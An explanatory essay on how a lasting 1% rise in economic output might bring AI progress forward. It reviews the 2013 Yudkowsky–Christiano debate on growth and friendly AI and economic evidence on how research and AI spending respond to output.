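# Economic growth and the pace of AI research: how much a one per cent boost in output could change the timing of AI progress

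## How could a larger economy speed up AI research?

AI companies pay for researchers and computer chips with money from customers and investors. In a larger economy, customers and investors have more to spend, so AI should progress somewhat faster. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers concerned with the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in 2013 over whether the effect is large enough to matter.

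The time shift is how much sooner AI would reach a given level of ability if, from today onward, the world economy produced 1% more than it otherwise would have. That level could be, for example, succeeding at half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a month. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems in roughly this way, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecasts on METR's measure.

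"Output" here means gross domestic product, or GDP: the monetary value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. Callen explains in *Gross Domestic Product* that only final goods are counted, to avoid double counting, so a loaf of bread counts but the flour in it is not counted again. He also distinguishes nominal output, which rises when prices rise, from real output, which rises only when the economy produces more. The 1% boost must be in real output, because if every price rose by 1%, AI companies would take in more dollars but could not buy any more chips with them.

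### Three boosts that look alike for a year

"One per cent more output" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in size. The economy might produce 1% more for a single year and then fall back to its old path. It might move to a path 1% higher and stay there, which is a level boost. Or it might grow by one percentage point more every year, which is a growth-rate boost. Take an economy with an output of 100 that would otherwise grow at 2% a year:

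| | No boost | 1% more for one year | 1% higher lastingly | One point more growth every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after 1 year | 102.0 | 103.0 | 103.0 | 103.0 |
| Output after 5 years | 110.4 | 110.4 | 111.5 | 115.9 |
| Output after 10 years | 121.9 | 121.9 | 123.1 | 134.4 |
| Extra output, all 10 years together | – | 1.0 | 11.2 | 63.9 |

After one year, the three boosts are indistinguishable in the statistics because in each case the economy has just grown by about 3%. After ten years, the economy with the growth-rate boost is about 10% larger than it would have been, the one with the lasting boost to its level of output is still 1% larger, and the one with the one-year boost is no larger. Over the decade, the growth-rate boost yields more than sixty times as much extra output as the one-year boost.

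People confuse raising the level of output with raising its growth rate, and not only in arguments about AI. President Trump and his advisers used to say that tax reform would permanently lift American growth from roughly 2% a year to 3% or more. Page, in *Tax Reform Affects The Level Of Economic Output*, answered that a good reform would more likely raise the level. Growth runs faster while the economy climbs to its new level, then drops back to the old rate. If a tax cut leads companies to invest in more machines, for example, more machines wear out each year, and replacing them eventually absorbs all the additional investment. Page allows that new technology can raise the long-run rate, but he thinks economists know too little about where technological progress comes from to say which policies would produce it. Theorists also disagree about whether a policy can raise growth permanently.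 According to *The fiscal mix and output*, a note from the OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, a one-off change speeds up growth only for a while in neoclassical growth theory, whereas in endogenous growth theory things like investment and education can speed it up for good.

The question about the month-long software tasks concerns the lasting boost to the level of output. In the example economy, that boost brings every later level of output forward by about six months, the time that 2% annual growth takes to add 1%. AI progress may come forward by a different amount, because AI ability doesn't necessarily rise in step with output.

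### From output to money

A larger economy could bring AI advances forward through four steps. Extra output has to increase spending on AI research, the money has to buy more people and machines, these have to raise the rate of progress, and the higher rate has to make advances arrive sooner. Each step can shrink or enlarge the effect, and these changes multiply. In a made-up example, if a 1% rise in output raised AI spending by only 0.5%, and higher chip prices offset half of that increase, research would gain 0.25% more people and machines. If excited investors instead raised AI spending by 3% and prices held steady, research would gain 3% more, twelve times as much.

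The pass-through is the percentage by which spending on AI research rises when output rises by 1%. A pass-through of 1 means that AI research keeps the same share of the economy. The pass-through could be lower if, for instance, companies set their research budgets years ahead and stuck to them. It could be higher if a stronger economy made investors more willing to bet on risky technology.

If AI spending kept its share of the economy, a 1% boost in output would raise it by 1%, however small that share is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On that assumption, a 1% boost would add about $10 billion. Not all of it would go to research, because the same data centres also run finished models for customers,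 and many do work unrelated to the leading AI companies.

In late 2026, much of the research on the most capable general-purpose models happens at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips and give their AI labs a share. Computing is the main expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on it in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Salaries cost much less, at least where the accounts separate them. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on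 research computing and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI took from the company's listing documents.

### From money to research inputs

AI research needs researchers, engineers and computing power. Money buys these, but not at a fixed rate. If chipmakers cannot produce more this year, companies with extra money bid up the price of chips. If a hundred labs want the same few hundred specialists, salaries rise. Over a longer period, extra money could buy more computing power, because bigger orders give chipmakers a reason to build factories and improve their designs.

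Which inputs matter most is disputed. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers and assume that progress in methods depends only on computing power. They call this assumption plausible but say they chose it partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they include human researchers in an appendix. If they are right, spending more on hiring does little to speed up progress unless it is accompanied by more chips.

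AI research uses computing power, or "compute", in two ways. Training compute goes into making a particular model, while experimental compute is used to test ideas for better models, mostly on a smaller scale, before researchers commit to a big run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on all their research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. The final runs took about 10% at OpenAI in 2024 (some $500 million out of $5 billion), 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data for training later models. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but the pattern is the same in all three companies, which differ considerably in size and business. An extra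 dollar for research computing would therefore probably go mostly to trying things out.

Experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same ability with less computing power. Suppose a company needed 1,000 chips for three months to train a model last year and can train an equally good one this year with 300 chips of the same type in the same time. Its algorithms have become a bit more than three times as efficient. Algorithmic progress can also be measured by how much more able a model has become for the same training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains estimates of both.

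Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so a company that doubles its training compute and triples the efficiency of its methods has six times the effective compute. The measure is handy because it gives a single quantity that rises whether the money went into chips for training or into research on methods. (Some economists use the phrase differently. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) it means the research work that AI systems themselves supply on the available chips.)

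The multiplication is a simplification, though. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually infer it from the gains in ability that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Many of the improvements so far have also helped mainly in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this problem with an extreme case where better algorithms raise ability only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a boost that funded new methods but no additional chips would not raise ability until more chips arrived.

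### From research inputs to the rate of progress

Doubling the number of people on a task does not always halve the time it takes. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks contrasts reaping wheat, which can be divided almost perfectly among workers because they don't need to consult each other, with bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

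Brooks thought most software work falls between tasks that can be divided freely among workers and tasks that, like childbirth, can't be divided at all, and that it is often closer to the second kind than managers like to believe. New people need training, usually from the colleagues who were doing the work. Team members also have to keep one another informed. If everyone on a project must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of 4 has 6 pairs and a team of 40 has 780. Brooks concluded, "oversimplifying outrageously", that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

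Parallelisation means dividing research among people or machines that work at the same time, such as testing fifty variants of a training method on fifty groups of chips. Serial depth, or "serial research depth" in Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, is the number of steps that must come one after another, as when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next. More money can pay for more parallel work at each step, and faster chips may shorten the step, but a bigger budget will not let anyone run the follow-up before the first experiment is done.

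Economists compress all this into one number, the parallelisation exponent, written λ (lambda). If other things stay the same, the rate of discovery is proportional to research inputs raised to the power λ:

rate of discovery ∝ (research inputs)^λ

When λ is 1, 1% more research inputs speed up discovery by 1%. When λ is 0.5, 1% more inputs speed it up by about 0.5%, and doubling the inputs speeds it up by only 41%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When it is below 1, research teams working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

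All of this assumes that extra output reaches research as more researchers and more chips, which might not be so. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that if the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and no newcomer has to learn the background from scratch. On this view, growth would make research less parallel and would help work that is hard to divide. This seems right for growth that saves researchers time, whether through better software or a shorter commute. It applies less when growth reaches a laboratory as a larger budget, which mostly buys things that run in parallel.

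### From the rate of progress to dates

Faster progress has to last for some time to change when an AI advance arrives. A laboratory that works slightly faster for five years gains more than one that does so for five weeks, so the lasting boost and the one-year boost could have quite different effects on AI even though they look identical at first. Progress may also get harder over time because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, in which case part of the additional effort only keeps progress from slowing. However, better AI systems can help with the research that produces their successors, so a small early gain can lead to further gains.

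Extra economic output would also take time to affect AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume for simplicity that new computing power takes effect at once, but they note that in reality there is a delay between getting the chips, finding better methods and putting a finished model into use, if only because training takes time. For example, stronger growth this month would not bring forward the release of a model already halfway through its training run.

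## Why did anyone think a 1% boost could matter?

The 1% boost comes from an argument over whether economic growth is good. In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked the readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where many people worry about advanced AI, whether humanity would be safer if the economy grew more slowly. He had grown up thinking of growth as one of the main reasons life is better now than in the Middle Ages. He still thought growth would be good in a future of steady technological progress, but he expected a race instead.

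### The case for slower growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that the future depends on whether the first powerful AI is a "Friendly AI" (the FAI of the title), meaning one that has goals that are good for people and keeps them as it improves itself. He thought that building one would require a mathematical theory of how a system can rewrite itself without changing its goals, and possibly also a way to give it the right goals to begin with. Each insight would build on earlier ones, so the work would have to be done largely in sequence. People building an unfriendly AI could cobble together many separate pieces and use computing power to make up for what they didn't understand. A richer economy has more researchers and more computers, and he expected both to help the unfriendly side more. He would have preferred unfriendly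 AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

A made-up example shows how even 1% might matter. Suppose the theory needs six insights, each of which takes four years and has to wait for the one before. Safe AI then takes 24 years, however many people work on it. Suppose also that AI in general needs a fixed amount of work, which people can divide freely and would finish in 25 years. If a slightly larger economy pays for 1% more of that work every year, they finish about three months earlier. The safety researchers still finish first, but their lead shrinks from twelve months to nine. If their lead had been only two months, the boost would have made them lose. Nobody knows the lead in advance, so the boost slightly raises the chance of losing.

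Yudkowsky expected readers to reply that growth also funds safety research. He agreed, but wrote that it funds other AI research too, which makes better use of the money. He gave the same answer to people who hoped that a richer world would produce more geniuses, or would discover sooner how to make people more intelligent.

In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky wrote that deliberate attempts to slow world growth would probably have very small marginal effects, and that many of them would be risky. He was asking instead whether a good person should take or pass up chances to help growth that came along. He had his own ideas for raising growth, such as a network of robotic electric cars, but was reluctant to promote anything that would leave everyone worse off if it worked.

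### Christiano's five premises

Christiano answered in the comments that this was very unlikely to be the biggest effect of economic progress. He listed five claims that he thought the argument relied on, and the 1% boost appears in the last of them. Yudkowsky later gave his own odds for most of the list:

| Premise, in short | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Future welfare depends mainly on whether people get friendly or unfriendly AI | At most 50% | 5:1 to 10:1 (83–91%) |
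| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | At most 50% | No odds; he didn't see the relevance |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI keeps its goals | At most 50% | 2:1 to 4:1 (67–80%), jointly with the next row |
| What makes that theory hard, compared with unfriendly AI, is mainly its serial depth | At most 50% | Included in the row above |
| A 1% boost in economic activity this year has a non-negligible effect on how parallel the relevant AI work is | At most 50% | 10:1 or better (91% or more) |

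If the five premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them hold would be about 3%. Christiano put the figure below 1%, which is what five independent premises at just under 40% each would give.

Christiano then guessed how much harm growth would do if the whole story were true. A sustained 1% increase in productivity might make the future 0.1% worse, and each year of it 0.002% worse. Multiplying 0.002% by a 1% chance that the story is true gives 0.00002%, or one part in five million, which he called ridiculously tiny. He thought even someone with no particular opinion about growth should expect its other effects to be larger.

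The multiplication is correct, but Christiano didn't derive either of his guesses about harm, and he put a question mark after them. His final figure is also for a boost that lasts one year. His guess about the harm from a sustained boost is fifty times as large, and multiplying it by a 1% chance gives 0.001%, or one part in 100,000. This is still small, but it is the relevant figure if output stays 1% higher.

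Yudkowsky had asked about a much bigger change in his post, which compared worlds whose economies grow by 4% and by 1% a year. After twenty years, the faster-growing economy would be about 80% larger than the other. It is quite possible that three extra points of growth every year would greatly change the timing of AI and that 1% more output for one year would barely change it, so people disagreed partly because they were considering different boosts.

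### Yudkowsky's odds and the "unpacking fallacy"

Yudkowsky objected to the list itself. He wrote that people who have learned that a conjunction is less likely than any of its parts can make almost anything look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps. He called this the "unpacking fallacy". Before the moon landing, for example, someone could have listed many things that supposedly had to go right. Some would have proved unnecessary, and the list would have left out other ways of reaching the moon.

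He thought Christiano's list had the same faults. It seemed to him that Christiano had counted one claim twice by listing both the need for a theory of stable goals and the serial depth of that theory. His own argument needed only the claim that safe AI involves some problems that require deep insight and don't divide well among researchers, while there are many ways to throw together an unfriendly AI. He also didn't see why the argument required AI to arrive soon. Eighty years would have been better news than twenty, but it would not have convinced him that there was enough time.

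The odds Yudkowsky did give multiply to between about 50% (83% × 67% × 91%) and 66% (91% × 80% × 91%). Combined with Christiano's guesses about harm, they imply that one year of a 1% boost makes the future about 0.001% worse and a sustained boost makes it 0.05% to 0.07% worse. The two men's probabilities differ by a factor of fifty or more, but the effect is small even with Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky would have rejected this multiplication for reasons beyond the double counting. He thought the premise about the 1% boost made no sense as a separate question. If the long-run future depends on AI, today's growth matters in the long run only through its effect on AI, and a wealthier planet will have more AI researchers, other things being equal. A product of 50% also leaves open the other half of cases, where the argument about serial depth fails and growth might be good for the long-run future,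 neutral, or bad for some other reason.

Yudkowsky cared about the sign of the effect and was willing to neglect its size. His case rested on two claims: growth puts more resources into both friendly and unfriendly AI, and unfriendly AI is more likely to benefit from parallel work than friendly AI is. Anyone who wanted to show that growth was good on balance would have to find a stronger opposite effect that held up when broken down in the same way. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to welcome growth or regret it. It doesn't establish that a 1% boost has a noticeable effect, and his remark about very small marginal effects suggests that he didn't think it did.

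Christiano was not persuaded that he had committed a fallacy. He thought that most events that can be made to look unlikely by unpacking them really were unlikely beforehand, like the winning number in a lottery. He also thought that the opposite view could not be unpacked in the same way, because Yudkowsky's story can fail at any one of several points. There might be many approaches to AI, some of which turn out well and some badly, or there might be one problem that people have to solve in advance. In some of these cases, having more people work in parallel would help. He compared AI to a dam, which engineers need to understand before they build it. Nobody would expect them to understand it less because more of them were working on it.

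Chris Hallquist, a commenter in the thread, summarised psychology experiments on something similar. In a 1994 paper by Tversky and Koehler, people gave a higher probability that someone had died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. Doctors at Stanford made the same kind of mistake about a hypothetical patient. But these lists join alternatives with "or", whereas Christiano's joins requirements with "and", and Hallquist concluded that the studies did not address what Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter, Nick Beckstead, added that the studies show that people are inconsistent, but not which way of asking gives the better answer.

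### A million workers for one year

Christiano thought that the effect of economic progress on AI depends on how close in time it is to the work on AI. Growth in 1600 or 1800 surely mattered mostly for other reasons. He imagined a million knowledge workers arriving in the year he was writing and leaving the next. He thought Yudkowsky had to believe that these workers would obviously make the relevant AI work more parallel. Christiano didn't find that obvious unless a large part of the relevant work was happening that year, which he doubted.

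Some arithmetic supports him about 2013. If the visitors raise the amount of AI research by 1% during a one-year stay, and AI takes fifty years of equal effort, they add one five-thousandth of the total work needed. But effort has grown over time, which makes the early years a smaller share of the total. If it doubled every year for twenty years, the first year would contribute only about a millionth of the work, and 1% of that is negligible. If the visitors instead came with four years left, their year would contribute a fifteenth of the remaining work. A boost that was irrelevant in 2013 might therefore matter in 2026, with close to $1 trillion a year going into AI chips and data centres.

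If the visitors write software that others keep using, or help build a chip factory, output also stays a little higher after they leave. A boost that disappears completely after one year is therefore a rather artificial case.

In another respect the thought experiment is too favorable to Yudkowsky's argument, because it adds people. Ordinary growth lets the same people get more done, which would make research less parallel, as *Economic growth and parallelization of work* argues. Christiano came to agree, and in his last comment he told Yudkowsky that he probably had the sign of this effect wrong. Christiano allowed an exception, that growth might draw people from other jobs into AI, but he expected only a little of that.

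### What kind of growth?

The highest-rated direct reply to the post, by Kawoomba, questioned whether total output was the right measure. Kawoomba wrote that research is such a small part of world output that almost anything else can outweigh the effect of growth on it. A cold war between China and the United States, for example, would slow both economies but speed up research on technology with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. Another commenter, roystgnr, wrote that growth sums up nearly everything people do, so it can't change while all else stays equal. To make the question definite, one has to say what caused the change.

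A 1% boost in output raises AI research by 1% only if research keeps its share of the economy. Suppose that AI research takes up 1% of an economy of 100. If the economy grows to 101 and the share stays the same, research rises from 1 to 1.01. If the economy shrinks to 99 but a government, alarmed by a rival, raises the share to 1.2%, research rises to about 1.19, an increase of about 19%. Growth figures alone are therefore a poor guide to whether AI research will speed up. They can still be used to estimate the effect of a larger economy if nothing shifted the share, and Yudkowsky's claim that a wealthier planet has more AI researchers was about that effect.

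Yudkowsky was also much surer that slower progress in computer chips would be good than that a recession would be. Another reader asked what would happen if chips improved only as fast as the economy, by 4% or 5% a year. Yudkowsky thought such a world would have a much higher chance of survival, because its AI researchers would have weaker hardware and would need better algorithms to make up for it.

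### Does growth favour safety work?

The commenter owencb thought Yudkowsky needed to compare how much AI work and safety work each respond to economic growth. Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%.

Suppose that researchers can divide both kinds of work freely and that AI arrives after a fixed amount of AI work. If a boost raises AI work by 1%, AI comes about 1% sooner, and safety researchers have about 1% less time. For small changes, then:

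change in safety work done before AI arrives ≈ rise in yearly safety work − rise in yearly AI work

If the boost raised annual safety work by 1.5%, about 0.5% more of it would get done in time, but if it raised that work by only 0.5%, about 0.5% less would. Yudkowsky's argument concerns serial safety work, which can't be divided among researchers. This work loses 1% of its time however much funding it gets, so the elasticities matter less when more of the work is serial.

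owencb leaned towards optimism about the elasticities. Safety research brings little short-term profit, and he suspected that richer societies spend proportionally more on such luxuries, while AI research in general can attract money by being useful. He also doubted that serial work must stay serial. Institutions such as peer review already let mathematicians build on the work of people they have never met, and new ones keep appearing. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* uses a similar idea in its model of research, where better technology raises the limit on how much work people or machines can usefully do in parallel.

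Wei Dai, another commenter, had argued on the other side that slower growth leaves more time for something to change before unfriendly AI arrives. Yudkowsky added that the change would probably come from the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose members try to reason carefully and to do as much good as they can. He said these movements were growing faster than the economy, so a slower economy would give them longer to grow before AI arrived. To owencb this was perhaps the strongest single reason to think that growth was bad at the time, but the argument depends on how much a slower economy would slow the movements too. He guessed an elasticity between zero and one and saw no way to measure it. Nobody in the thread produced data on any of these responses, although Yudkowsky suggested checking how the state of the economy affects science funding.

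Christiano also had a broader reason to think that growth helps, which is that it speeds up the things people are trying to do, such as educating their children, governing themselves better and doing science. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and he thought it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. A faster-growing world would therefore have made more deliberate improvements and suffered fewer disasters by the time it reached any given technological milestone. He judged that the lower risk of war alone would outweigh the effect on parallel AI work by several orders of magnitude.

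Yudkowsky asked how exactly this would make AI go well. Christiano gave the example of someone deciding whether to run an AI or wait, who correctly waits because the people around them are better at recognising good arguments. Yudkowsky replied that faster growth would bring the same decision forward, with less serial thought done before it. To isolate the effect of speed, he proposed imagining a world that was as rich in 2003 as ours was in 2013 because the previous century of progress had taken ten years less. He asked whether that world would be in a better position to build safe AI.

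Christiano's answer is strongest for things whose pace doesn't depend on economic growth. People in the faster world would have aged ten fewer years along the way, and fewer earthquakes would have struck. War is harder to judge, since economic and technological change can create new weapons and rivalries as well as prosperity, and Yudkowsky didn't think it obvious that moderately slower growth leads to war. The time horizon can also matter. A commenter on *Existential risk and economic growth*, a later discussion of a model of growth and human extinction, noted that many of its graphs cover hundreds of years. Over the first hundred, the risk of extinction seemed to rise when growth accelerated, and people who worry about AI mostly look 20 to 100 years ahead.

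Christiano was more guarded about growth in a 2014 essay on the value of progress. He still thought it greatly improves people's lives over the next century or so. But he argued that technological progress can't continue forever, so in the very long run a society that advances faster mostly reaches the same place sooner. If the world of 1900 had replaced that of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and afterwards much the same things would have happened a hundred years early. Speed would matter more if the main dangers came on fixed dates, as an asteroid might, but he thought people create nearly all the serious ones, and faster progress brings those forward too. He thought the idea that rapid progress makes a society better at handling its problems was too speculative to rely on.

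He thought that changing which things go faster, so that people learn to solve problems sooner than they learn to cause them, was about ten times as important. The argument was general, and he thought he could have made it just as well in 1500, but AI was one of his examples. He wrote that faster progress in AI would greatly benefit people alive today, and that understanding where AI is going is probably even more important, because it makes a bad outcome less likely instead of bringing every outcome closer.

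## If output rises by 1%, how much more is spent on AI?

Economists have studied Yudkowsky's question about science funding and the economy for decades, mostly by comparing companies' research budgets in good and bad years. Their results point to a pass-through of about 1, meaning 1% more output goes with about 1% more research spending. For AI, a pass-through anywhere from 0.5 to 2 is plausible, because nobody has measured it directly and AI companies differ from those studied.

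### If AI kept its share of the economy

AI spending equals output multiplied by the AI share of output. For small changes, the percentages add up:

rise in AI spending (%) ≈ rise in output (%) + rise in the AI share (%)

A natural starting point is to assume that the share of output spent on AI stays constant, which means a pass-through of 1. If the whole economy is 1% larger, customers have 1% more to spend on AI products and savers have 1% more to invest, so a company that spends a fixed fraction of its revenue on research will spend 1% more.

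The share can still rise for other reasons. If a popular new product triples the AI share over five years, and would also have tripled it in a slightly smaller economy, the pass-through is still 1. The pass-through differs from 1 only if the boost to output itself changes the share.

It could do so because companies invest for the sake of future profits, which needn't move in step with output. Sedgley, Burger and Tan use a simple model of this in *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies* (2018). (R&D is research and development.) A company chooses its probability of making an innovation that would earn it π in long-run profits. The cost rises with the square of that probability, so each further step is more expensive than the last. If *c* stands for how costly research is, the most profitable budget is:

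research spending = π² / 2*c*

A lasting boost that raised π by 1% would raise this budget by 2%. If salaries and chip prices also rose by 1%, *c* would rise too and the budget would grow by only 1%. A one-year boost would barely change long-run profits, and so would barely change the budget. These numbers depend on the assumed cost curve. If costs rose with the cube of the probability, the 2% would become 1.5%.

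By contrast, a company in the model that can't borrow as much as it wants spends a fixed multiple of its current earnings, so 1% more earnings pay for 1% more research even if the increase is temporary.

Share prices and borrowing costs can matter much more than any of this. A textbook formula values a company at next year's payout to its owners divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return investors demand and *g* is the rate at which they expect payouts to grow. With a payout of $1 billion, an *r* of 8% and a *g* of 4%, the company is worth $25 billion. Raising the payout by 1% makes it worth $25.25 billion. If the payout stays at $1 billion but investors expect growth of 5%, the company is worth about $33 billion, and raising money for new data centres becomes much easier. But a rise in *r* from 8% to 8.04% would cancel the gain from the higher payout. AI investment could therefore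 stay the same if a slightly larger economy came with slightly higher interest rates.

Expectations about AI do change this fast. Between January and July 2026, Wall Street's average forecast of that year's capital spending on AI rose 50%, from roughly $485 billion to about $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). No revision to the outlook for the US economy was nearly as large.

### Research spending in booms and slumps

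In theory, companies should do more research in a recession. They have fewer orders to fill, so they lose fewer sales by moving people from production to research. Economists trace the idea to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought slumps could be useful for innovation.

In practice, companies mostly do the opposite. *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004) compared growth in US output with growth in private research spending and in the number of scientists and engineers doing the research. Both tend to be procyclical, meaning they rise and fall with output, although they match the official recession dates less closely after 1980. *On the Cyclicality of R&D* (Ouyang, 2007) found the same in 20 US manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998.

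The most useful estimate comes from Sedgley and colleagues, who studied business research spending in 22 advanced economies between 1982 and 2011. When a country's output grew one percentage point faster than was normal for that country, its research spending grew 0.995 points faster than normal, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.3. The effect was similar in booms and slumps, at 0.8 when output growth was above the norm and 1.1 when it was below.

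Part of the effect may come in later years. When the analysis lets research growth carry over from one year to the next, a 1% rise in output immediately raises research spending by 1.05%, and about 24% of any change in research growth persists into the following year. Including later years, the total increase is roughly 1.4%.

The estimate is an average over many countries and years, and growth in output explains only about a tenth of the variation in research growth. Over the whole period, research grew by 5.1% a year and output by 2.6%. By design, the analysis excludes this long-run rise in the research share and measures only departures from it.

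Most of these departures were also temporary, whereas the boost considered here is lasting. Companies might ignore a good year but respond to a permanent improvement, which would make the figure for a lasting boost higher. Barlevy cites work by Comin and Gertler, who found that research also moves strongly with output over longer cycles of 8 to 50 years.

### Do companies cut research because they can't borrow?

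Economists disagree about why research falls in slumps. The reason matters for AI because the companies that pay for most of the data centres are among the richest in the world. If research falls only at companies that run short of credit, a company with plenty of cash might not respond to the economy at all.

*Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) supports the credit explanation with data on 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms that could borrow freely did more research when business was bad, as Schumpeter's idea suggests. Research became procyclical as credit got tighter, but only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets that a lender could seize.

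Barlevy's American data suggest the opposite. He looked separately at listed companies with at least $50 million in cash, about the top fifth of his sample, and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million (both in 1996 dollars). The research spending of these richer companies followed the business cycle more closely than that of the whole sample.

His explanation is that rivals learn from an innovation and improve on it, so the inventor collects mainly the early profits. Profits are highest in booms, so that is the best time to have something new to sell. In the published version of the paper, *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (2007), he concludes that companies probably shift more of their research into booms than is good for society.

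However, Barlevy measured how closely research and output move together, not how many per cent research changes when output changes by 1%. Two companies' research budgets could both move perfectly in step with output while one changed ten times as much as the other. His result is good evidence that rich companies respond, but it doesn't show how strongly.

Sedgley and colleagues found evidence for both explanations. After they controlled for company borrowing, research remained procyclical, with a response still close to 1. But scarce credit made slumps worse, mainly in the recession of 2008–09. In 2009, US output growth was 5.6 percentage points below average and research growth was 9.3 points below, a ratio of about 1.7. They attribute roughly half of the fall in research growth to the recession itself and half to its combination with tight credit.

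### Venture capital

Young AI companies usually depend on venture capital, which specialised funds invest in start-ups in exchange for shares. This funding is more sensitive to the economy than ordinary research budgets are, at least for the youngest companies. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) studied four decades of US venture deals and found that during recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the amount invested in them by 39%. They found no measurable change in late-stage deals, though the dollar figures are too noisy to rule out a sizeable fall.

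These drops are far out of proportion to the change in output. If a recession left output 3% below its previous path, a fall of 39% would amount to 13% for every 1% of output. But 13 would be the wrong pass-through for a 1% boost to output, because in many recessions share prices also collapse and uncertainty rises, and such a boost would not have the opposite effects.

Howell and colleagues think much of the fall comes from a shortage of funding rather than a lack of good ideas. Funds hold on to cash because they may have to rescue companies they already own and don't know when they can raise more. Three of their findings fit this explanation. Deals fell by similar amounts in most industries, including biotechnology, where demand depends little on the business cycle. Companies that a fund already owned received a larger share of the deals. Start-ups that happened to have raised money in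 the six months before a recession kept producing patents of the usual quality. A revised version, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the swings in highly innovative work mainly to young companies in start-up hubs, where investors take more risks in good times.

By these standards, OpenAI and Anthropic are well past the threshold for late-stage companies. The evidence on early-stage deals is more relevant to small labs that might one day compete with them.

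### How far this carries over to AI companies

The companies in these studies spent most of their research money on people. Barlevy notes that labour is the main input to ordinary research, so research should be cheaper in slumps. He cites a model by Aghion and Saint-Paul in which research uses finished goods instead of labour and rises in booms. AI research is closer to that model because computing is its largest expense. If anything, this is a reason to expect AI spending to follow the economy more closely than spending on ordinary research does.

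The large cloud companies have also become more dependent on outside money. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, infrastructure spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew by about 23%. Epoch AI expected spending to overtake that cash in the third quarter of 2026, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that it did so in the second. At Amazon, cash from operations rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

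All five are still profitable, but they are turning to loans, new shares and leases to cover the difference, as FactSet (2026) describes. Alphabet alone raised $85 billion by selling shares. When they paid for everything out of their own cash, a rise in interest rates or a fall in share prices mostly affected their shareholders. Now it can also affect how many data centres they build, so the French results are more relevant to them than they were a few years ago.

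The response may also be weaker. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI looks at how Anthropic pays for its data centres and concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. If a company can already raise the money it wants and is waiting for chips or electricity, a 1% rise in output won't change its plans much in the short run.

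Finally, averages over 22 countries smooth out the peculiarities of thousands of firms, but there are only five or six large AI companies, and they make very big decisions. One chief executive's view of the future can therefore outweigh the business cycle. This makes any estimate of the pass-through less certain, but doesn't push the pass-through itself up or down.

### How large is AI spending compared with the economy?

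Estimates of AI spending as a share of US output range from under 1% to almost 4%, mainly because they count different things and cover different years.

The narrowest estimate of AI spending, from Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), counts AI-related data centre buildings, computers and networking equipment in the United States. Official statistics don't separate AI servers from office computers, so Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP and treats everything above that line as AI. The resulting figure would be too low if companies bought fewer ordinary computers to pay for AI ones, and too high if they bought more of both.

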